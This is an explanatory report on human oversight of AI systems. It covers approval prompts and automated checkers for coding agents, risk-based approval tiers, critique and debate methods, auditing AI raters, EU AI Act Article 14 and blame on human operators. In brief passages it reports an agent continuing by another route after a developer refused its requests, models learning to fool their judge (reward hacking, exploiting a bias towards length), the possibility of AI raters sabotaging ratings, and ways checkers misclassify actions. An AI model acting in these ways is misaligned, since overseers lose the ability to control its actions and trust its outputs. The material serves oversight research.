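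There is a good argument for role separation, even without a measured effect. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver something, they weren't going to read anything. A colleague without that deadline would have less reason to approve the change without reading it, but would also know less about its purpose.

Batch review suits only actions that someone can still undo, because the reviewer sees the batch after the agent has done the work.

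The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement, and want to save people's attention for decisions that do. Adding friction to every command would probably lead more users to turn the prompts off, so it makes sense only where prompts are few. A checker is one way to reduce their number.

The two sides disagree about what happens to people after a checker takes over routine approvals. When the checker stops after three blocks, the agent turns to the user, who may not have looked at the work for an hour. Mitchell and colleagues would expect a poor decision, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about operators who suddenly have to take over. Defenders of the checker can reply that clicking "allow" 200 times never kept anyone informed, and the 5% figure supports them. Settling the matter would require testing whether people who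 had left the routine steps to a checker for some months could still judge a plan.

### Showing consequences instead of commands

Either way, some prompts remain, and people need to be able to judge them. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The two most detailed kinds of prompt contained the same facts. One listed them as a log, and the other also combined them to state the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

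| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence as well seems to have helped further, but this difference may be chance, since its 95% interval after adjustment runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether or not the prompt stated the consequence.

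The better prompts, which state the consequences of an action, also take longer to review. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them, compared with about 27 minutes on prompts with short descriptions. Spending that long on each prompt is reasonable for ten important decisions but hard to imagine for several hundred routine ones. Real violations are also much rarer than one in two, and people tend to miss a larger share of things they rarely see.

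The system that supplies these statements keeps its own record of which files came from which, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account. It can also block actions without human involvement. In tests with two small models, blocking cut runs with an unsafe action from 110 to 13 out of 240, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the record is incomplete, with a note of what is missing.

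Another way to find out what a command does is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that does this and produces a short report of the command's effects. The paper examines two tasks that Claude Code's checker had allowed. In one, a tool for deploying a program also overwrote part of its source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, but the reports showed the damage.

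An AI model reads the report in this system, but a person could too, since the median length is 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 150 words. The two cases were hand-picked, so they show only that the method can work. The method also suits some actions better than others, since a sandbox can reveal that a command deletes a table but not how patients will react to a letter.

### Scaling approval to risk and reversibility

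In May 2026, Singapore convened researchers, AI developers and officials, who concluded that people can't approve every action in an agent's long chain of actions and should instead decide at set points. An organisation chooses these points by how risky and sensitive an action is and whether it can be reversed. It can then relax its approval rules as an agent proves reliable.

An agent's good record does not rule out rare disasters. If an agent completes 300 actions of some kind without harm, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions). That may be low enough for editing a draft, but not for changing a hospital's live database. A good record on low-risk actions also provides little evidence about dangerous ones.

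Suppose a hospital uses an agent to maintain its appointments software. The table sorts ten of the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it.

| Action | What a mistake could do | Undoing it | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the program's code | Very little | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Run tests on an isolated copy with invented patients | Break the copy | Discard the copy | Automatic |
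| Edit code in its own working copy | Introduce a fault | Restore the old version | Automatic |
| Install a software package the project already lists | Break the working copy | Remove the package | Automatic |
| Add a new outside package to the project | Introduce faulty or hostile code | Remove it before release | Batched |
| Prepare a day's code changes for the shared version | Introduce faults that affect colleagues | Reject or reverse the changes | Batched |
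| Archive old branches on the shared server | Hide work someone needs | Restore from the archive | Batched |
| Read real patient records to trace a fault | Expose private information | Impossible | Individual |
| Change the live appointments database | Lose patients' appointments | Slow, perhaps incomplete | Individual |
| Message 2,000 patients about a changed clinic | Make patients miss appointments | Impossible | Individual |

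"Automatic" here means no person approves the step, though an automated checker can still examine it. The agent's code edits reach a person later, as part of the day's batch.

Reading patient records needs individual approval because nobody can take back a disclosure. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. The hospital should also require individual approval for the branches if the agent were to delete them instead of archiving them and there was no backup.

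The 2,000 messages need only one approval, because a prompt for each message would recreate the original problem. The reviewer should see the text, the list of recipients and the reason for the change on one screen.

If the agent takes 200 actions in a day, perhaps 180 run without approval, 17 go into three batches for approval and 3 need individual approval. The reviewer then makes 6 decisions instead of 200. Answering 200 prompts at 16 seconds each would take about 53 minutes, while spending five minutes on each of the 6 decisions would take half an hour.

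The sorting works only if the system puts each action in the right category, and a command's name can mislead, as the deployment tool's did. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, then simulated banning each category in turn. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have covered. Anything the system can't classify should therefore go to a person, although actions it confidently misclassifies will still get through.

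The hospital also has to decide what a refusal covers. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another method. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. A reviewer who refuses the message to patients should be able to rule out both the particular command on the screen and the outcome, for instance by telling the system that the agent may not contact any patients today.

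## Using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone

Rest, clearer prompts and fewer interruptions help only reviewers who know enough to judge the work. The people who rate AI models' answers increasingly lack that knowledge. Developers use these ratings to train and evaluate models, so a model can learn mistakes that its raters didn't know enough to catch.

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well on their own. Many researchers call it scalable oversight, but Jain and colleagues avoid that name because it can also mean supervising a very large number of outputs.

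### How a wrong rating gets into a model

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that opens files only from a folder called /safedir. The model's program checks whether the file's address begins with "/safedir". This looks right and works in ordinary use, but the address of a folder called /safedir_old begins the same way, so the program will also open private files stored there. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses a flaw of this kind as an example. Such a flaw could spread through training.

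1. The model writes several answers to the request. One has the flawed check, and another has a longer check that is secure.
2. A rater who doesn't know about the flaw prefers the first answer because it is shorter and easier to follow.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to predict which answers raters will prefer. It gives the flawed check a high score.
4. Training adjusts the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The flawed check becomes more common, including in answers that no person ever rates.

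Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Mistakes that most raters share do more damage because the reward model can't distinguish them from a real preference. Training on human approval can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing, according to research cited in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", and it found hundreds of errors that the raters had missed.

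### Scoring non-experts against experts

A test of amplified oversight needs a task that its participants can't judge but someone else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model in any way they like, without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. If a method works repeatedly under these conditions, there is some reason to trust it on tasks where no expert knows enough to score the result.

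In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants chatted with an Anthropic model but couldn't retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialist exam questions. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a roughly 5,000-word story, which was too long to read in that time.

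| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, using the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the AI, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but worse than experts. They learned to ask the model for separate facts before asking for an answer, and to ask for quotations they could find in the story.

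The test conditions were favorable in some ways. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it. The researchers also dropped two of the ten participants because they had scored 84% and 89% without help and could hardly count as non-experts. Participants also became overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but the group was right on only 81% of those.

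A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests a less encouraging reason for the gain on the exam questions. Participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, which would beat both parties without anyone catching the model in an error. That advantage would shrink as models come to know everything their users know. (Longer conversations may also just mean harder questions.)

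The same researchers ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were unlikely to know anything about these subjects that the model didn't. In the first experiment, 192 people were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after chatting with an OpenAI model, which was right 75% of the time by itself. In the second, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 also gave them a list of points to check. Ten people who searched the web without AI help also scored 73%.

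The research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who finds that three of an answer's four claims are true may become surer of its conclusion, even if the conclusion depends on the fourth. Better lists might have helped more, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful. Newer models could probably write better lists, but their remaining mistakes may also be harder to find.

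The DeepMind fact-checking experiments had the same structure. Bridgers described the raters as weaker fact-checkers than the AI, and the AI as weaker than experts. People and AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI's confidence determined which sentences people checked.

### Critique

In critique, a model reads another model's answer and lists its flaws, and a person uses the list to rate the answer. Saunders and colleagues trained models to do this in 2022. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to its own raters' work with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code.

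Training a critic raises the original problem again, because a rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is valid, or to notice what the critic missed. The researchers therefore had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and record what they had done. Contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the same code, knowing where at least one real bug was. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT in the same way that ratings of answers are used to train ChatGPT.

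The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT came from the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. When contractors judged critiques without knowing who had written them, they preferred CriticGPT's to a person's in more than 80% of comparisons on planted bugs and 63% on ChatGPT's own bugs.

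CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints, and the researchers could adjust the length to favor catching more real problems or raising fewer false and trivial ones. An invented bug can damage training as much as a missed one, because a rater who believes it will mark down a sound answer, and the model being trained will learn to avoid code that was fine.

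Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it produced more thorough critiques than they wrote alone. These human-AI teams caught a similar number of bugs to CriticGPT working by itself and invented fewer. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, which probably explains both results, since deleting a comment can remove an invented bug but can't find a new one.

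Whether this counts as complementarity depends on the measure. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT as a case where the person and the AI together did no better than the AI alone, which is true of the number of bugs caught. McAleese and colleagues say the teams did better than the model alone could, because CriticGPT could not catch as many bugs while inventing as few, however long its critiques were. The second measure is more useful for training, because missed bugs and invented bugs both distort the ratings.

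AI critique has since spread well beyond code. An AI system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers sent for full review at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that surveyed authors and committee members preferred the AI's reviews to human ones on some points, including technical accuracy. The system also found more weaknesses than a simpler AI reviewer on a new benchmark. Neither result shows whether committees made better decisions, and a reader who couldn't have found a paper's errors alone may also be unable to tell a correct criticism from one that is plausible but wrong.

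### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If so, a model trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

Most of the early experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Suppose the question is whether the captain knew about the leak. A lone adviser who wants the judge to answer no can leave out the page where the engineer tells the captain. In a debate, the opponent can quote that page. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, many of the judges' errors with a single human adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

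If the judge has already read the story, a debater can't reveal a passage the judge hasn't seen. The debaters can still point out a contradiction or explain a passage, but they can also talk the judge out of a correct reading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes early results that mostly fit this account. Michael and colleagues, and then Khan and colleagues in 2024, found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the judge couldn't see the text. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used AI judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when no information was hidden from the judge.

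In the new experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judges knew little about the subjects being debated, but the researchers did not hide a text from them. The debates were about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic airliners. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the comparison condition, a single copy defended an assigned statement, true or false, while the judge asked questions. Across five experiments, 507 people took part, whom the researchers chose so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

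| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges improved significantly after reading a debate, but not after questioning a single adviser. Combining several judges' votes raised scores, but having judges discuss the debate before their final answer did not. Judges who were at least 75% confident afterwards were right 74% of the time, so a developer could give more weight to ratings people were sure of.

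The gain from debate is less certain than it looks in the table. The debate group started well below the other group, so it had more room to improve. If it had 92 judges, as the percentages imply, the 95% interval for its final score runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. With that many judges, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and a single adviser could also easily be due to chance.

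The people who saw debates also scored far below AI models that answered the questions directly. Five models, all weaker than the debaters on standard tests, scored between 85% and 93% without seeing a debate. A developer who wanted correct answers to these questions would have done much better to ask any of the five models.

In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported no published test in which human judges using debate or any similar method did better than people who were simply given a modern model's preferred answer and its reasons. Carro and colleagues did not run that comparison either. Defenders of debate can reply that the comparison assumes an honest model, and debate is meant to protect people from a dishonest one. In these debate experiments, a single adviser represents a dishonest model by defending the wrong side half the time. But most models in use give the answer they rate as most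 likely, and a person who accepts it will usually be right.

Some evidence suggests that opposed arguments help people when the model is wrong, which is when help matters most. In the first *Confirmation bias* experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs replicating. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiments, a one-round debate consisting of two opposed reports had no such effect.

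Replacing the human judge with an AI gives inconsistent results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used disputed claims about COVID-19, human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges told to adopt people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. But in the 2026 experiment, when the AI judges had no assigned beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of the five models, GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance.

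### When the assistant has the same blind spots

An assistant can only help with errors it notices, and it may miss the same errors as the model it checks if both learned from the same data. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of known bugs, one that people had planted and one that people had already caught. Neither set could contain a bug that both people and the model overlook, which is the kind a shared blind spot would produce.

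Training can make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors in 1,000 answers. Of these, 80 are of a kind the critic catches 90% of the time, and 20 are of a kind it catches 10% of the time, so it catches 74 in total. Raters mark down answers with errors they can see, so training reduces the first kind from 80 to 20 but leaves the second at 20. The model now makes 40 errors instead of 100, but the critic catches only 20 of them. Its sensitivity has dropped from 74% to 50%, although nobody changed the critic. A developer who still relies on the old figure will be too confident that the critic will catch the remaining errors.

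An AI critic may not need to be more capable than the model it checks, because finding a flaw is often easier than avoiding one. In support of this, CriticGPT found errors in the work of related models that people had judged flawless. But *Confirmation bias* cites a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve from scratch.

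Using different models for the two jobs should also reduce the overlap. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. Panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Different models can still share a mistake. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that two models may both judge an answer to be balanced when an expert would not.

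### When the assistant persuades instead of informing

A critic or debater trained to convince a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that a more capable single adviser made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, however, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, perhaps because the extra skill helped the side arguing for the truth more.

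Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems by having it try to convince a smaller Gemini model, acting as judge, that its solutions were right. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without an opponent, the model's scores from the judge kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers then added a critic that earned points by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong.

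With the critic, the judge kept distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, and accuracy didn't fall after its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

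The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew longer and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also restricted what the critic could explain. The researchers think debate training probably leads critics to exploit the judge unless someone adds restrictions. They could find this weakness because they had the correct answers. A human judge might have other weaknesses, and on a task without an answer key, nobody would see the critic exploiting them.

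Both objections limit where these methods are safe to use. Critique and debate are most likely to work when the judge can check the decisive point directly, for instance by running the program on a file in /safedir_old. They are weakest when the judge has to take the assistant's word for it. Splitting a task into parts can also give the judge something to check directly, but when Xu and colleagues tried this, the AI left the deception out of its list of parts.

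### Rating answers or auditing AI raters

Developers increasingly have AI models rate answers, which leaves people to take on other roles. In Constitutional AI, people write rules and an AI rates answers against them. People can also audit the AI raters by comparing some of their ratings with an expert's. *ExCritique* (2026) describes this as a new task, judging the judge.

Measuring an AI rater's accuracy takes far fewer expert reviews than training a model does. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of expert work, and each careful review takes 50 minutes, as it did for the CriticGPT contractors. That is enough time for 1,200 reviews, which would be very little training data but can measure the average accuracy of an AI rater that handles millions of answers. If the rater is right 90% of the time, reviewing 1,200 randomly chosen answers will estimate that figure to within about two percentage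 points. Because so few reviews are needed, the developer can hire only people who are able to judge the work, even if there are few of them.

A good average can hide rare disasters, just as an AI agent's good record can. A dangerous mistake that the AI rater makes once in 1,000 answers has a 30% chance of never appearing in the 1,200 reviews. People who rate many answers see more of the odd cases, although they may not recognise them.

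Jain and colleagues give three reasons to expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become better on average. First, AI may still fail unexpectedly on some problems, and a person with different weaknesses makes the pair harder to fool. Second, an AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings, and organisations have far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest AI. Third, information about what people value comes from people, and their values change.

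Even if a model could eventually predict people's verdicts very accurately, its developer could confirm this only by comparing the predictions with people's actual decisions, and would have to repeat the comparison as values changed. This is a good reason to keep consulting people, but it doesn't show that they should rate millions of individual answers. Jain and colleagues accept that people's role may shift towards training and evaluating AI raters, which people already do, and towards writing the rules.

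Rules and audits don't remove the need for amplified oversight, however. Anyone can write the rule that a program must not open files outside the permitted folder, but an auditor checking an AI rater that passed the "/safedir" program still has to notice that the program also allows access to /safedir_old. If the auditor misses this too, the audit will record the rater's mistake as a correct rating. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* found that a leading model agreed with experts much less often than a version given the experts' reasoning, and that rewriting the leading model's instructions did not close the gap. Experts therefore have to judge individual cases first, whether the developer uses their judgements to train the AI rater or to check it.

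It makes sense for AI raters to do most of the rating, while experts with AI assistance review a random sample and the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It's unclear how close developers are to this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

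## Giving reviewers authority and assigning responsibility

An expert who finds a dangerous mistake can prevent harm only if the organisation lets them act on it. A reviewer may have an override button but no time to work out when to use it, or may know that using it will count against them. The organisation can still name that reviewer as the person who made the decision.

### Four conditions for a real veto

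Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer can reliably reduce risk only by meeting four conditions. The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. They need epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. They also need self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull job can take away, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and have no stronger interest in letting it pass. An incompetent reviewer is unlikely to meet these four conditions, though competence isn't a separate condition.

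Suppose a child-protection agency receives reports of possible neglect, and software recommends either closing each report or sending a social worker. A reviewer has to approve or change 420 recommendations in a seven-hour shift, which leaves one minute for each. Overriding a recommendation takes another ten minutes because she has to write a report for her manager, and her quota stays the same.

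**Causal power.** She can change what happens to a child if the agency acts on her override. If her manager routinely restored the software's recommendation, the override would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. She cannot pause the software. If a data fault caused the software to close every report from one school, she could only override those files one at a time.

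For epistemic access, the reviewer needs enough time to notice a bad recommendation, though she doesn't need to know everything about the family. In one minute she can read the software's summary but not the child's history, so if the summary leaves out an earlier hospital visit, she won't find it.

**Self-control.** She has to give the 400th file the same attention as the first, and the quota leaves no time for a break.

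**Fitting intentions.** She may care a great deal about the children, but the quota gives her a reason to agree with the software. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong, she should override 21 of them. Reporting those overrides would take 210 minutes, half her shift, and leave her 30 seconds to read each of the 420 files. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may accept a bad output if they have to report an override and doubt that they can justify it.

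She therefore formally has a veto but can hardly use it. More training would not help much, because the obstacles are the quota, the summary and the paperwork, all of which the agency controls. The agency could count an override as 11 files, since an override takes 11 minutes. It could also ask for written reasons on a random sample of the files where she agreed, so that agreeing isn't always the easier choice. She would get through fewer files under either change, so the agency would need more reviewers.

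Sterz and colleagues also say that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control over it. On this view, the reviewer is not to blame for missing a hospital visit that she had no time to look for, even though her name is on the file. (Legal responsibility may work differently.)

These conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment, and they don't specify how much time reviewers need. To find out, the agency would have to measure how many bad recommendations its reviewers catch at different speeds. Good intentions are also hard to guarantee, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that reviewers are more likely to have them when their work is motivating and satisfying. A badly designed job can lead people to override correct outputs so that they feel needed.

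### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. It requires designers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make effective human oversight possible while the systems are in use. The table's first column summarises the abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*, and the second shows how Sterz and colleagues relate these abilities to their conditions.

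| What the reviewer must be able to do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
| Stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar | Causal power and self-control |

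The list in Article 14 applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so a particular system may not need everything on it. The Act has little that corresponds directly to the requirement that reviewers have fitting intentions. Its penalties give organisations a reason to comply, but Article 14 doesn't protect a reviewer whose manager resents her objections. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list mentions the system's output but not its input, although a reviewer may need to see that the software is working from the wrong data.

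Automation bias is the only psychological problem named in Article 14. Sterz and colleagues find this odd, because exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can also make oversight fail. Article 14 requires helping people stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not reduce it much. In the trial described earlier, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's mistakes.

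Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces from a distance. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%, but if the same resemblance fools them both, they could both confirm up to 30%. Discussing the match before deciding may also reduce the benefit of having a second reviewer.

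The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings could lead to someone's detention, so the exception may remove the second check where the consequences for a person are most serious.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

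If the child-protection software counted as high-risk, its provider could supply a working override and clear instructions, but the agency could still make them useless by setting a quota of one file a minute. The agency's duty as deployer therefore matters most to this reviewer. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job.

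These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) by the law firm White & Case. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the sectoral laws listed in Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the relevant chapter, which contain both the provider's duties in Article 14 and the deployer's in Article 26.

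The delay was partly meant to give policymakers more time to produce standards and guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Spain's AI supervisory agency has a *Human oversight guideline*, but it refers to the June 2024 text and is national guidance, not the Commission's. As Sterz and colleagues explain, following a technical standard only creates a presumption that an organisation has complied, so in a dispute a court still has to decide whether the oversight was effective.

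### The case against relying on oversight rules

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty mainly restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

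An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without reading it. Even reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. London police, for example, judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were correct. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

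Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may not change any sentence. If scores may change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were good enough for that, instead of relying on judges to correct them.

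Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who check a system's output. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that made the system and the police chief blamed the police investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

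Green therefore wants agencies to show that their staff can oversee an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, which it could not do for uses that violate basic rights. It would then run experiments on how people work with the algorithm, usually with members of the public first and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would review the evidence and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which city departments need the council's approval.

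The best defence of oversight rules is that many of the failures happened under conditions an organisation can change. A reviewer who misses errors when given one minute per file might catch them when given ten. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people did catch automated errors. In one, which Green also acknowledges, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. A legal duty to give reviewers authority and support also lets them cite the law when a manager refuses to provide these. Without such a duty, an organisation could install a system that nobody on its staff has the power to stop.

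This defence is a reason to improve oversight rules, but it doesn't answer Green's demand for evidence. If the right conditions make reviewers effective, an agency should be able to show this in a test. Good reviewers also can't prevent the harm a system does even when it is accurate. Green argues that police face recognition would still expand surveillance if every match were right, and that effective reviewers would make the technology harder to oppose.

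Placing the burden of proof on the new system and not on the existing way of making decisions can also cause harm. If the child-protection agency's staff already miss many children in danger, a year of experiments and hearings could leave some of those children at risk. A small trial in which staff decide every case before seeing the software's recommendation would produce evidence sooner and with less danger.

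### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, without the usual protections against dangerous manoeuvres. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

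Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, and Elish says these pilots should have had the knowledge and time to do so. But the aircraft's design made this harder. The two pilots could not feel each other's movements through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

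The official French report described a combination of causes, including the system's feedback to the pilots and their lack of training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the autopilot controls.

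After the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. The federal investigation later found that the company had done little to keep its operators attentive.

Elish does not claim that operators never make mistakes or that they always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had identified it before most people heard of the accidents. She interprets a few well-known cases and focuses mostly on public perceptions, so her work can't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve.

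An organisation can make unfair blame less likely by recording who controls each choice before anything goes wrong. The table does this for the child-protection agency.

| Choice | Who controls it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the software | Head of the agency | Harm from a system that was not good enough to use |
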